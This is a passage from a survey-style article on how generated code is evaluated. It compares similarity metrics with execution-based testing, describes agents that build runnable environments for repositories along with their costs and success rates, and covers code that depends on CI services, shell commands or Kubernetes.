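Dristi and Dwyer made the pairs from reference solutions in the HumanEval, MBPP, APPS and PIE benchmarks. To get programs that look different but do the same thing, they asked GPT-4 to make the originals faster, for instance with a better algorithm or by storing results for reuse. PIE already contained slow and fast versions of the same program. To get programs that look almost the same but do something different, they used the tool MutPy to make small changes, such as deleting an operator. They ended up with 465 optimised and 2,652 mutated programs.

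They measured behaviour by differential fuzzing, which means running two programs on many automatically generated inputs and comparing the results:

functional similarity = inputs on which both programs give the same output ÷ all inputs

Random inputs are often meaningless, so the input generator needs constraints. If a function expects a sorted list and its length, for example, the generator has to sort the list and count its items. Dristi and Dwyer had GPT-4 write these constraints from the task descriptions and checked them by hand. They then ran each pair of functions on 2,000 inputs and each pair of complete programs on 1,000, repeated this five times and averaged the results.

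The result still depends on the choice of inputs. Dristi and Dwyer give the broken palindrome checker a functional similarity of 0.00, but both versions return `False` for `abc`, the original because `a` and `c` differ and the broken one because the middle letter equals itself. The mutation is a serious bug, since the two versions disagree on every palindrome with at least one letter, but their similarity isn't exactly zero for strings in general.

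As the pairs' designers intended, the optimised programs score higher on functional similarity than on surface similarity, averaging 0.985 and 0.644. The mutated programs show the opposite pattern, averaging 0.093 on functional similarity and 0.922 on surface similarity.

#### What happened to the four scores

Dristi and Dwyer tested CodeBLEU, CrystalBLEU, CodeBERTScore and CodeScore. Of the four, only CodeScore was trained on the results of running code. It is a language model that estimates from the text alone how closely a program's behaviour matches the reference.

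The first test used 1,000 pairs from PIE in which both programs do the same thing. All four scores depended on how similar the programs looked, which a measure of behaviour would not. The rank correlation with surface similarity was 0.88 for CodeBERTScore, 0.87 for CodeBLEU, 0.59 for CrystalBLEU and 0.35 for CodeScore. The result for CodeBLEU is unsurprising because one of its four parts compares syntax trees. The result is more damaging for CodeBERTScore, which is meant to capture more than surface similarity.

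The second experiment used distinguishability, a measure that CrystalBLEU's designers had introduced to show its advantage over BLEU:

distinguishability = average score of equivalent pairs ÷ average score of non-equivalent pairs

A value above 1 means that equivalent programs score higher on average. CrystalBLEU's designers had formed the non-equivalent pairs by matching solutions to different problems. Dristi and Dwyer did the same with PIE, then replaced those pairs with mutated programs that never gave the same output as the original in testing. They repeated the procedure ten times, with 100 equivalent and 100 non-equivalent pairs each time:

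| Score | Equivalent pairs | Unrelated pairs | Mutated pairs | Distinguishability, unrelated | Distinguishability, mutated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBLEU | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.97 | 2.97 | 0.51 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 8.60 | 0.40 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| CodeScore | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 1.33 | 0.60 |

CrystalBLEU fell from 8.60 to 0.40, a drop of 95.3%. Its earlier score was high because it removes common n-grams, and solutions to different problems share little else, so the denominator was almost zero. But anyone who scores generated code is comparing two attempts at the same problem, so the ability to distinguish solutions to different problems is of little use.

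All four metrics ended up with a distinguishability below 1 in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment, so on average each gave a broken program a higher score than a working one. That result matters more than the size of the drop, which doesn't prove that CrystalBLEU is the worst of the four. Zhou and colleagues had already shown that distinguishability is easy to manipulate. They raised CodeBERTScore to a high power, which increased its distinguishability to 120,000 without changing how it ranked any pair of programs. CodeBERTScore fell by only 28% in Dristi and Dwyer's experiment largely because it gives high scores to everything, including 0.71 to unrelated programs.

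The third experiment measured how far each score was from the functional similarity. On an older test set for CodeScore, the average error was 0.27 for both CodeBLEU and CrystalBLEU, 0.57 for CodeBERTScore and 0.08 for CodeScore. On LoCaL, the errors were 0.80, 0.73, 0.79 and 0.75 respectively. Answering 0.5 every time would give an average error of at most 0.5. The comparison is slightly unfair to CodeBLEU because, unlike CodeScore, it was not designed to predict the share of matching outputs.

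LoCaL is designed as a worst case, so these errors do not estimate how often similarity scores mislead in practice. Mutated programs make up 85% of its pairs, and about 60% of those programs had a surface similarity of at least 0.90 and a functional similarity of at most 0.10. None of the 854 pairs in the older test set met both conditions. The older set therefore could not expose this weakness, but it also suggests that pairs this extreme may be uncommon unless someone creates them.

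Dristi and Dwyer also retrained CodeScore on LoCaL's pairs. Its error on pairs it hadn't seen fell from 0.46 to 0.07, while its error on the older kind of data rose from 0.44 to 0.48. This result is promising but ambiguous, because programs in LoCaL that look almost identical usually behave differently, and programs that look different usually behave the same. A model could therefore do well by learning to give similar-looking programs lower scores. The training set was also small, with 2,026 pairs.

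Researchers still use these scores despite their weaknesses. Dristi and Dwyer searched for papers from 2021 to 2025 that used any of the four in an evaluation, leaving out those that only mentioned them. CodeBLEU was the most common, used in 93 papers.

### Near misses in ordinary completions

Realistic mistakes can also be very close to the reference. *DELULU* (Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of completions in which a model fills a gap in the middle of a file. Each of its 1,951 samples has a correct completion and a wrong one that differs only in a single method, parameter, variable or import that doesn't exist. A typical mistake is `df.remove_nulls()`, which looks natural in code that uses the data library pandas but crashes because pandas has no such method. Erfanian and colleagues ran every sample in a container to confirm that the correct version worked and the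 wrong one produced the expected error.

Edit similarity barely drops when a model gets a method name wrong. If the only error in a 200-character completion is an eight-letter method name replaced by another of the same length, the score is still at least 0.96.

Claude Sonnet wrote the wrong completions, which were deliberate errors like LoCaL's mutations. But Erfanian and colleagues also had 11 openly available models fill the gaps, and every model family reproduced some of the planted mistakes, in 0.7% to 2.0% of samples. That share is small, but it counts only one particular wrong answer for each gap.

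### Ranking whole systems

Naik's audit shows how much better similarity does when the aim is to rank models. He reports both BLEU and the pass rate for all ten models, converted here to a scale of 0 to 100:

| Model | HumanEval BLEU | HumanEval pass rate | MBPP BLEU | MBPP pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 32.5 | 66.5 | 30.1 | 80.2 |
| CodeQwen1.5-7B | 26.7 | 65.2 | 31.7 | 61.9 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 26.0 | 59.8 | 12.8 | 36.6 |
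| GPT-3.5 | 26.6 | 56.7 | 24.6 | 78.6 |
| Magicoder-6.7B | 25.1 | 54.3 | 16.0 | 52.9 |
| CodeGemma-7B | 21.3 | 50.0 | 8.5 | 49.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 19.9 | 48.8 | 14.0 | 45.1 |
| StarChat2-15B | 11.1 | 36.6 | 15.1 | 53.3 |
| WizardCoder-13B | 5.8 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| CodeLlama-13B | 3.2 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

For ten models tested on HumanEval, BLEU and the pass rate put 44 of the 45 pairs in the same order, and differ only on DeepSeekCoder and GPT-3.5. This is surprising, because similarity scores barely predict whether a single program passes. They probably agree partly because the models share the same tasks, so an unusual reference solution lowers every model's score, and partly because better models write more conventional code even when they fail. The models' wide range of ability also helps, because almost any sensible score would put GPT-4 ahead of a model that passes 2% of its tests.

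On MBPP, the two scores rank 39 of the 45 pairs of models the same way, but some of the disagreements are large. GPT-3.5 passes 78.6% of the tasks and CodeQwen only 61.9%, yet CodeQwen scores 7.1 points higher on BLEU. That gap is above Evtikhiev and Sokolov's five-point minimum, so a researcher with no tests would have chosen CodeQwen with some confidence.

On HumanEval, CodeBERTScore ranks StarChat2 last, with a score of 0.500, behind WizardCoder and CodeLlama, although StarChat2 passes 36.6% of the problems and the other two pass about 2%. StarChat2's score on MBPP is an ordinary 0.807, so perhaps its HumanEval answers had an unusual format or extra text around the code. Whatever the cause, m₀ and m₁ evidently differed between models, and averaging over more problems would not have corrected the ranking.

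Other comparisons are also mixed. In Ding, Kumar and colleagues' comparison of CodeGen models, edit similarity and pass@1 gave the same order, but models from one family presumably write in much the same style. On ODEX, Wang and colleagues found that similarity rankings of three Codex models only partly matched the execution rankings. Even when the order matched, the differences in similarity were mostly out of proportion to the differences in pass rate. BLEU and ROUGE followed the pass rates more closely than chrF and METEOR did. Evtikhiev and Sokolov, however, had found that chrF matched human grades much better than BLEU did, even though their short snippets came from the same collection as many of ODEX's tasks. There seems to be no similarity score that a researcher can safely choose in advance.

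*DELULU* reports both kinds of score for more recent models. The best model's completions passed 84.5% of the time, but no model had an edit similarity above 0.77. Some of the shortfall from a perfect score of 1 must come from mistakes and some from correct code with different wording. Edit similarity alone can't show how much comes from each. This matters more as models improve, because when most completions work, differences in wording may account for most of the difference between models' scores.

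Similarity scores are therefore most reliable when the difference between models is already obvious, such as between a strong model and a very weak one. They can also help track one model through training, because its code style changes less than style varies between models from different companies. They are a poor substitute for running the code when two strong models have similar scores.

### Similarity as a measure of usefulness

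A program can fail its tests and still save someone time. *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models* (Dibia, Fourney and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a function that counts even and odd digits. The generated version fails because it doesn't handle negative numbers, but a programmer can fix it by taking the absolute value first. The generated version's edit similarity is 0.93, which reflects its usefulness better than the failing test result does.

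The researchers recruited 49 professional programmers and showed them solutions that five Codex and CodeGen models had written for HumanEval problems. The programmers first judged whether the generated code and the reference solution did the same thing, without knowing which was which. They then learned which one the model had written, rated how useful it would be as a starting point, and estimated how much work it would take to correct. After removing three unreliable participants, the researchers had ratings for 290 pieces of code.

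Usefulness correlated at 0.94 with estimated effort (counting less work as better) and at 0.87 with perceived accuracy. Of the automatic scores, passing the tests correlated most strongly with usefulness, at 0.62, followed by edit similarity at 0.48 and BLEU at 0.36. Passing the tests also predicted the effort of fixing the code better than edit similarity did, at 0.62 against 0.48, even though edit similarity is supposed to represent that effort. The number of characters to change is a poor guide to the work involved, since finding a one-character bug can take longer than renaming ten variables.

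Naik found a strong rank correlation (tau of 0.72) between CodeBERTScore and edit similarity, which he calls "editing effort", and suggested using embedding scores to measure that effort. The correlation shows that two ways of comparing texts agree, but it doesn't show how well either one reflects a programmer's work.

Similarity did add something that the tests missed. Only two of the 77 programs that passed got a rating below "somewhat useful", so a pass was a very good sign. A failure was less informative, because the programmers rated 90 of the 213 failing programs, or 42%, at least somewhat useful. Failing programs with low edit similarity were usually of little value, while those with high edit similarity ranged from useless to excellent. Dibia and colleagues therefore combined the two:

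combined score = min(1, pass + edit similarity)

Here "pass" is 1 or 0, so a program that passes gets full marks however it is written, and one that fails gets its edit similarity as partial credit. The combined score correlated with usefulness at 0.70, more strongly than either part alone.

The study probably favours similarity a little, because the programmers could see the reference solution and judged effort by how hard it would be to turn the generated code into something similar. The researchers also chose extra problems on which tests and edit similarity disagreed, so the correlations might differ in a typical sample. They measured opinions about short, self-contained functions from models that are now obsolete, not the time spent fixing the code. Still, the combined score uses similarity sensibly, to grade failures after tests have identified them, though this means researchers can't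 use it without tests.

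## How hard it is to build an environment in which code runs

The combined score requires running a repository's tests, which need a working environment. In 2023, Ding, Kumar and colleagues thought it would cost too much to build one for every project. Language models now do most of this work and can set up many ordinary repositories for between a few cents and a few dollars each. They fail on many others, and the benchmarks leave those projects out.

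### From source code to a test result

Building an environment starts with a base image, a ready-made container that holds an operating system and usually one version of a programming language. Code may not run on a version it wasn't written for. *SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026) keeps separate images for versions 11, 17 and 21 of Java's development kit. A wrong choice of image can take a long time to discover. *Speculative Forking* (Shi, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent setting up FrostDB, a database written in Go, from an image without Go tools. The first attempt ran for 19.3 minutes before failing because the tools were missing, and a second attempt with Go installed took another 9.1 minutes.

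The environment also needs system libraries, which belong to the operating system rather than the programming language. In the Ruby project rubyzip, the command that installs Ruby packages failed while compiling one of them, and the agent tried adding system packages such as `zlib1g-dev`, part of a compression library. The command for adding a system package depends on the base image, since Debian uses `apt` and Alpine uses `apk`.

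The project's own packages can go wrong in less obvious ways. A Python file that contains `import docx` needs a package called `python-docx`, but there is another package called `docx`. Pan, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction*, show an earlier agent, Repo2Run, installing the wrong one because it had lost track of a requirements file it had read. Without a lockfile, which records the exact version of every package, the installer may also pick newer versions that the code can't use.

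Projects in languages such as C++ and Rust have to be compiled, and recompiled whenever the code changes. If an evaluation script inserts a model's code without recompiling, the tests run the old program.

The test command has to run from the right folder, since one repository may contain several projects, and it should print the name and result of every test. A small program called a log parser then turns the output into a list of tests that passed, failed or were skipped. C++ projects use several testing tools with different output formats. In Scala, the order and names of the tests can change from run to run, so Badertdinov and colleagues prefer to read a structured report file.

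Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RepoLaunch*, sorted their setup agent's failures by cause. They labelled 200 by hand and had a language model label the rest, so the shares are approximate. In C and C++, 61.2% of failed builds ran out of time or memory, under a limit of 30 minutes per command. In Java, builds most often failed because the agent couldn't compile the project (21.7%), and in JavaScript and TypeScript because it couldn't work out how to run the tests (33.2%). Between 9.7% and 20.7% of failures, depending on the language, happened because that version of the project's source code was broken. When a project built but the agent failed at a later step, the most common cause in every language was the log parser.

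### When people did the work

People used to do most of the environment setup by hand, which kept benchmarks small. SWE-bench's multilingual successor has only 300 tasks from 41 repositories, which Li and colleagues take as a sign of how hard the manual work was. Studies of automatic setup were also small. *HerAgent* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developers of two earlier setup agents had tested them on only 40 and 50 projects.

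With the first version of RepoLaunch, from 2025, people still had to pick out the commands that had worked and check the finished environment against the developers' fix. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps to test RepoLaunch. The current version has produced 1,077 tasks from 431 repositories in six groups of languages, and people only have to design the kind of task.

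### How a setup agent works

A setup agent proposes a command, runs it in a container, reads the output and tries again. The one in SWE-rebench V2 first reads the project's instructions, build files and automatic test configuration. It then sends one command at a time and sees at most 64 lines of output from each. Once the tests run, it writes a file that lists separately the commands that installed the project and those that run its tests, leaving out any that failed. A script repeats the installation from this file to confirm that it works, and a language model writes the log parser from examples of the output. The agent needs about 25 turns per repository.

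Badertdinov and colleagues compared the agent with a fixed sequence in which a model reads selected files, writes the commands and revises them from the error log. They used 103 tasks from existing benchmarks, each from a different repository, and counted a setup as correct only if exactly the same tests revealed the bug as in the manual setup. The fixed sequence succeeded 12.1% of the time and the best version of the agent 27.1%. When each had ten attempts, the share of tasks with at least one success was 15.7% for the fixed sequence and 62.7% for the agent.

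These are pass@k scores for setup. If every task had the same 27.1% chance of success, ten independent attempts would solve about 96% of them (1 − 0.729¹⁰), so some repositories must be much harder than others. Retrying is still worthwhile because a benchmark builder can recognise success, unlike a programmer choosing among k untested programs. The developers' fix is known, and in a good environment at least one test should fail without the fix and pass with it.

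RepoLaunch divides the work among several agents. One picks the base image. Another installs and compiles the project, and can search the web for help with errors. A third checks that most of the tests pass and sends the project back if they don't. The last agent writes the commands for rebuilding and testing, along with the log parser. Li and colleagues examined 100 projects that had passed the third agent's check and found only two incomplete builds.

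RepoLaunch built 84.9% of a set of 152 projects when its agent had a tool for editing files, and 78.9% without it. Li and colleagues normally leave the tool out because the agent might fix the bug that the task is about.

Waiting for slow commands wastes time, so Shi and colleagues' system, SpecBuild, tries several base images and installation plans in parallel. While a command runs, it also predicts how the command might fail and tests a repair in a second container. On FrostDB, this cut the time from 28.5 minutes to 11.4. Across a whole benchmark with the cheap model DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SpecBuild raised the success rate from 22.2% to 30.8% and halved the average time. Five independent copies of the basic agent reached only 24.8%, perhaps because they often tried the same plan.

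An environment that works for the agent may still be impossible to rebuild, because the agent changed the container in ways its final recipe leaves out. Pan and colleagues had several agents set up the same 200 Python repositories, then rebuilt each environment from its recipe. The rebuild failed for 22 of Claude Code's recipes and 33 of Repo2Run's, but for only one from their own agent, Graph2Env, which must repeat the whole installation in a fresh container before it can finish.

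### What counts as a working environment

Published success rates for setup range from under 10% to over 90%, and much of the difference comes from how papers define success. The weakest definitions require only that the packages install. A stricter one requires the testing tool to find the tests, which means loading every test file without running the tests. An even stricter measure is how many tests pass when they are run. For scoring repairs, the most relevant check is whether the tests reproduce a known bug and confirm its fix.

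Pan and colleagues applied two of these definitions to the same environments. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The older program pipreqs guesses the required packages from the source code without a language model.

| System | Repositories where all tests could be found | Average share of tests that passed |
|---|---|---|
| pipreqs | 10.0% | 11.6% |
| Repo2Run | 42.5% | 34.7% |
| RAT | 44.0% | 40.4% |
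| SWE-agent | 50.0% | 35.6% |
| SetupX | 52.5% | 45.9% |
| Claude Code | 71.5% | 50.3% |
| Graph2Env | 81.0% | 59.3% |

Every agent does worse when the tests have to pass than when they only have to be found. In Graph2Env's environments, over half of the failing tests had an error that usually meant a service such as a database wasn't running. Finding the tests doesn't start any services, so it can't reveal this problem. The only tool that doesn't do worse is pipreqs, probably because the whole repository fails the test-finding measure if one test file won't load, while tests in its other files can still pass.

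The gap between two systems also depends on the measure used. Li and colleagues ran RepoLaunch and SWE-agent, a general coding agent, on 152 tasks whose bug-revealing tests people had already verified. With Claude Sonnet 5, RepoLaunch built 138 of the projects (90.8%) and SWE-agent built 124 (81.6%), a gap of nine percentage points. The gap was 31 points for recovering the bug-revealing tests, which RepoLaunch did for 127 tasks (83.6%) and SWE-agent for 80 (52.6%).

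Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) report in *RAT* that 63.2% of tests passed in the Python environments their agent built, well above the agent's 40.4% in the table. The choice of repositories explains at least part of the gap. Huang and colleagues gave priority to Python projects that already had a container recipe or automatic tests, whereas Pan and colleagues favoured projects that an agent couldn't set up within ten steps. For other languages, RAT's success rate means something different. A JavaScript project counts as a success if `npm install` finishes, and that command mainly downloads packages.

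*HerAgent* proposes three levels: the project installs, its tests run, and the program itself starts. One successful command is enough for each level, and at the second level that command can simply print a version number. The third level is useful for people who want to use the software, since tests often replace parts of the program with stand-ins. But a researcher scoring generated code mainly needs the right tests to run, so reproducing a known bug is better evidence than starting the program.

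### Multi-Docker-Eval

Multi-Docker-Eval, which Fu and colleagues published in December 2025, uses that strictest check. It has 334 tasks from 40 repositories in nine languages. For each task, the agent receives the project, a bug report and the developers' fix, and must build an environment and write a script that runs suitable tests. The script must fail before the fix is applied and pass afterwards.

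The best of ten models, DeepSeek-v3.1, succeeded on 37.7% of tasks using an agent system called SWE-Builder. On average across the models, 36.1% of attempts failed because the container didn't build, and 18.1% because the test script was missing or wouldn't run. In another 12.7% of attempts, the script passed even on the unrepaired code, a mistake that a weaker measure would have missed.

About a fifth of the tasks were "easy", meaning that a short list of standard commands could build the environment. SWE-Builder solved only 39.1% of those and 28.4% of the others. Much of the difficulty must therefore be in writing the test script, so agents can build an environment for existing tests more often than the benchmark's low scores suggest.

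In October 2026, Shi and colleagues published results for newer models on the same benchmark. The last column here is the cost per attempt divided by the success rate, which gives the average cost of one working environment:

| Agent and model | Success rate | Model cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpecBuild, DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 30.8% | $0.05 | $0.16 |
| SpecBuild, MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 38.0% | $0.21 | $0.54 |
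| MEnvAgent, GPT-5.5 | 46.4% | $0.98 | $2.11 |
| SpecBuild, GPT-5.5 | 58.4% | $3.12 | $5.34 |

The last few environments cost the most to build. With GPT-5.5, switching from MEnvAgent to SpecBuild costs about $214 more per 100 tasks and yields 12 more environments, or about $18 for each additional one. It would make sense to try a cheap model first and use an expensive one only for the tasks the cheap model fails.

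The 2025 and 2026 results are not strictly comparable. SWE-Builder reached only 32.3% when Shi and colleagues ran it with GPT-5.5, less than Fu and colleagues got with DeepSeek-v3.1 a year earlier, so something other than the model must have differed. Within the 2026 results, a stronger model clearly helped, since replacing DeepSeek-v4-Flash with GPT-5.5 nearly doubled SpecBuild's success rate.

An agent's decision that it has finished is not a reliable sign that the environment works. With MiMo-v2.5-Pro, RepoLaunch submitted an environment for 63.8% of the tasks, but only 14.7% of all tasks passed the check.

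### Which languages are hard

Fu and colleagues found Go, Python and JavaScript easier than C++, Java and Rust, and explain this by how standardised the tools are. Go has one build system and one test command, while a C++ project may depend on particular compilers and system libraries. RepoLaunch's results with GPT-5 only partly agree:

| Language | Fu and colleagues: bug reproduced and fix confirmed (DeepSeek-v3.1) | Li and colleagues: project built and test log readable | RepoLaunch's model cost per task |
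|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 57.5% | 68.7% | $1.39 |
| Python | 47.9% | 76.2% (build only) | $0.66 |
| JavaScript (second study also TypeScript) | 45.8% | 82.2% | $1.73 |
| C and C++ | 33.3% and 18.9% | 71.2% | $2.68 |
| Rust | 20.8% | 58.5% | $1.48 |
| Java | 14.3% | 73.2% | $1.23 |
| C# | not tested | 87.6% | $1.78 |

Rust is difficult in both studies, but Java ranks last in Multi-Docker-Eval and in the middle in the other study, while Go drops from first to second-last. Multi-Docker-Eval has only four Java repositories, so one difficult project could account for much of Java's low score. The two studies also define success differently. Ranking languages by difficulty would require many more repositories and a single definition of success.

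### Does the objection about cost still hold?

The cost of model calls is no longer a good reason to avoid building environments. RepoLaunch spends an average of about $1.70 per attempt, so one attempt at each of the 5,993 repositories in M2RC-Eval would cost roughly $10,000. SWE-rebench V2's simpler agent costs $0.087 per repository, or about $520 for all of them, though it succeeds on the first attempt for only about a fifth of repositories.

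The cost per task depends heavily on whether one environment can serve several tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues work out the setup commands once per repository and reuse them for all its tasks. They spent about $1,900 on the setup agent for 32,079 tasks, or six cents each. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead had agents write an environment and a test script for each pull request. They spent $891,000 on 45,320 environments, almost $20 each, and ran 64 machines for about two weeks.

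Reuse doesn't remove the computing work. To check their tasks, Badertdinov and colleagues built 583,809 containers, which took about 26,400 hours of machine time, and the containers they kept occupy 26 terabytes. Few university groups could easily do that. But most studies need only hundreds of environments, and the large collections are free to download, although their containers may eventually stop working.

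Cost is therefore a weak reason to avoid tests on ordinary projects that have them. A better objection is that some projects currently can't be made to run on any budget. The best result on Multi-Docker-Eval still leaves over 40% of tasks unsolved. Stronger models will probably reduce that share, but they can't supply tests that a project never had or an access key they weren't given.

### The projects that drop out

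If a project won't build, a benchmark builder usually leaves it out and takes another. The benchmark then overrepresents projects that are easy to set up. Badertdinov and colleagues give the most complete account of what remains at each stage:

| What remains | Pull requests | Repositories |
|---|---|---|
| All those collected | 29,511,758 | 145,306 |
| Those that include tests | 8,593,722 | 101,958 |
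| Those also linked to an issue | 805,598 | 50,797 |
| Those in repositories that pass filters such as popularity | 583,809 | 21,692 |
| Those with a working environment and a test that confirms the fix | 41,349 | 4,006 |
| Those with a clear enough issue | 33,049 | 3,701 |
| Those with the same results in three runs | 32,079 | 3,617 |

Only 2.5% of the repositories remain at the end. Most are removed before any agent starts work. For the major languages, a repository needed at least 25 stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like") and 15 closed issues. Setup and the check of the fix then remove more than four-fifths of the repositories that reach them. The agent works out the commands from each repository's most recent task, so older tasks that needed different packages are more likely to fail.

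Li and colleagues started with 8,100 pull requests from popular repositories, in the six groups of languages other than Python. A language model rejected those with unreliable descriptions, which left 3,320. Of these, 2,698 built and 2,418 also got working test commands and a log parser. Only 1,077 had a test that failed before the fix and passed after it. At least in popular repositories, the lack of such a test excludes more tasks than failed builds do.

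RepoLaunch did better on the largest repositories than on medium-sized ones, which Li and colleagues attribute to better documentation and maintenance. They also found that broken source code and incomplete test suites were common reasons for failure, and programmers might most want help with projects that have these problems.

Benchmarks for setup agents have the same bias. Pan and colleagues first had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5, build an environment for each project to find out how many tests it should have. They prioritised difficult projects but excluded any that Claude Code couldn't set up in three attempts, because those had no test count. Graph2Env's 81.0% success rate therefore covers only repositories that another agent had already set up.

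It is unclear how much excluding projects that don't build affects scores of generated code. Models may write worse code in badly documented projects, in which case executable benchmarks overstate their ability. Alternatively, the excluded projects may just be large, or have unusual installation steps that don't affect how hard the code is to write. Similarity scores could help settle this because they can be computed whether or not a project builds. A researcher could hide lines from repositories that built and from ones that didn't, matched for language, age and size, and compare how well the same model restores them. A large difference would suggest that execution-based scores don't carry over to the excluded projects.

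## Code that needs a framework, special hardware or an outside service

Some programs can't run even after every package has installed, because they depend on something a container doesn't provide, such as a cloud account, a password, a graphics processor, a phone, or data that changes daily. Researchers can still compare the text of such code with a reference solution, run partial checks, or replace the missing part with an imitation.

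### Files that configure a build service

Many projects use a service such as GitHub Actions to rebuild and test their code after every change, a practice called continuous integration (CI). A configuration file lists what the service should install and run. *CIgrate* (Hossain and Ghaleb, 2025) used language models to translate these files between GitHub Actions and an older service, Travis CI. Both services use YAML, a text format that groups settings by indentation, but they name and arrange them differently.

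Hossain and Ghaleb scored the translations with CrystalBLEU, the version of BLEU that ignores very common sequences, and with cosine similarity. The latter turns each file into a list of word weights, a and b, in which rarer words count for more, and measures the angle between the lists:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Word order does not affect the score, so a file that ran the tests before installing the packages could still score a perfect 1. Two researchers wrote new GitHub Actions files for 153 projects as reference solutions, because a project's two files in the existing dataset sometimes dated from years apart and no longer did the same thing.

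The best model was a version of Gemma 3 trained on these pairs. When translating from Travis CI to GitHub Actions, it averaged 0.90 on cosine similarity and 0.74 on CrystalBLEU. All its files were valid YAML, and 89.3% passed a linter, a program that looks for known mistakes without running the files.

Adding three worked examples to the prompt of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, raised its CrystalBLEU score, which measures similarity to the reference, from 0.29 to 0.42. But the share of its files that were valid YAML fell from 28.1% to 2.0%. The model had copied the formatting of the examples and usually put a chatty introduction and code markers around the file. The service couldn't have read such a file, even though the configuration inside looked more like the reference.

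Hossain and Ghaleb then tried the trained Gemma model's files on 30 other projects, 15 in each direction. They checked each file with a parser and a linter, then ran it on the real service. Only nine worked the first time. Another 14 worked on the second try, four needed more tries, and three never worked. Typical problems were a wrong path, a wrong version number or a misnamed variable. A linter can't detect these because it checks only the configuration file, not the project.

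Which direction looked harder also depended on whether translations were scored by similarity or by execution. Translations into Travis CI had a lower cosine similarity, 0.76, but six of the 15 ran immediately, compared with three of 15 in the other direction. With so few projects, this may be chance, and scores for two different file formats aren't strictly comparable.

The researchers had planned to rely on developers' opinions. They sent their files to the maintainers of all 30 projects, asked for a rating from 1 to 5, and sent repeated reminders. Nineteen never replied and only one gave a rating, a 4, so the build results became the main evidence.

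Bogomolov, Eliseeva and colleagues (2024), in *Long Code Arena*, built a repair task around a real service, GitHub Actions. A model receives a project whose build has failed and proposes a fix. The benchmark uploads the fix to a copy of the project on GitHub, where GitHub Actions runs the build and reports whether it succeeds. Using the real service narrowed the choice of tasks. The team dropped builds that needed passwords or other secrets and those that took over ten minutes. They also reran every build with and without the known fix, and kept only those that still failed without it and passed with it. That left 77 tasks, 35 of which are pure formatting problems.

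### Shell commands that change the machine

A shell command acts directly on a computer's files, programs and settings. To test one, a researcher has to put the machine into a known state, run the command and check what changed. The correct result can also depend on when the command runs. For example, `find . -mtime -1` lists files changed in the last 24 hours, so its correct output can change from one day to the next.

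Vo, Paulovicks and Sheinin (2025) wanted to use generated Bash commands to fix faults in company computer systems. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reference-less Automatic Code Validation and Refinement*, they call execution-based scoring of Bash "complex and costly" and point out that it works only offline. An engineer can't safely test a command by running it on a failing server.

Vo and colleagues therefore used an LLM judge. A free tool, ShellCheck, first checks the syntax. The model then lists what the task requires, describes what the command does, and checks that each covers the other. This two-way check should catch a command that does too much, such as one that deletes all the log files when the task was to delete only the old ones. To test the judge, they ran the same commands on 150 existing execution tests. They report high agreement between the judge and the tests, and accuracy up to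 8% better than ICE-Score's, the earlier judging prompt. But all the judged commands came from one model, and a judge's accuracy can change with the model that wrote the code.

They also sent the judge's comments back to three models and let them try again. Measured by execution, pass rates rose for every model on all three groups of 50 tests. The gains ranged from two percentage points for GPT-4o on generic commands to 24 for Llama 3.3 on system administration. A two-point gain is only one more correct command, and on two of the groups Llama did slightly better when it reviewed its own work. Still, it makes sense for researchers to build the test machine once, to learn how far they can trust the judge, and for engineers to use the judge where nobody can run tests.

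### Programs written around a library

In another *Long Code Arena* task, a model must write a whole program that makes heavy use of a particular Python library. The 150 reference solutions are example programs that the developers of 62 libraries published to show how their software works. Each solution uses at least ten functions or classes found only in its library.

Bogomolov and colleagues scored the results without running them. They used chrF, which compares runs of characters, and a measure of their own:

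API recall = the reference's library-specific calls that also appear in the output ÷ all the reference's library-specific calls

GPT-4 scored highest, at 37%. Open models that hadn't seen any of the library scored between 7% and 11%, which suggests they didn't know it well.

API recall measures whether a model has found the right parts of a library, but not whether it has combined them correctly. If the reference solution makes ten API calls, a program that makes all ten in the wrong order and with the wrong inputs scores 100%, while a working program that replaces three of them with a newer shortcut scores 70%.

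Full tests would be hard to write for programs that draw a chart or train a model, but a researcher could at least run each program to see whether it crashes. This would catch invented function names and wrong inputs, but not a chart of the wrong data. Model calls for RepoLaunch, the setup agent from the previous section, now cost $0.65 per Python project, so one attempt at each of the 62 libraries would cost about $40, an option that didn't exist in 2024.

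### A cluster on one machine

Kubernetes runs containers on a group of machines, called a cluster, and programmers control it with YAML files. *CloudEval-YAML* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests generated YAML files on Minikube instead of a real cluster. Minikube sets up a virtual cluster on one computer and accepts the same commands. For each task, a script starts the virtual cluster, applies the generated file, checks the result and cleans up.

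One benchmark has 337 handwritten problems plus a simplified and a translated version of each, for a total of 1,011. Computing all the similarity scores took 21.9 seconds. Running the tests took over ten hours on one machine, more than 1,600 times as long, or under 30 minutes on 64 machines that shared downloaded files. Renting the single machine cost 71 cents, and renting 64 standard machines cost $5.51. The main expense was the more than 1,200 hours of labor spent creating the dataset.

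GPT-4 passed 51.5% of the tests, although only 9.2% of its files were identical to the reference. Part of the gap arises because YAML usually lets settings appear in any order. When Xu and colleagues compared the settings and ignored their order, 19.8% of GPT-4's files matched. They also calculated a score that let marked values vary, for example by accepting either of two versions of an operating system, and gave partial credit for the rest. GPT-4 averaged 0.641.

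Xu and colleagues then checked whether these similarity scores could replace the tests. They trained a classifier on the results of 11 models to predict which files from a twelfth would pass, and repeated this for each model. The predicted ranking was correct except for two models. The predicted pass rates were usually off by 5% to 30%, and in the worst case by 80%, so they concluded that accurate evaluation still required the tests.

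### Configurations that create real servers

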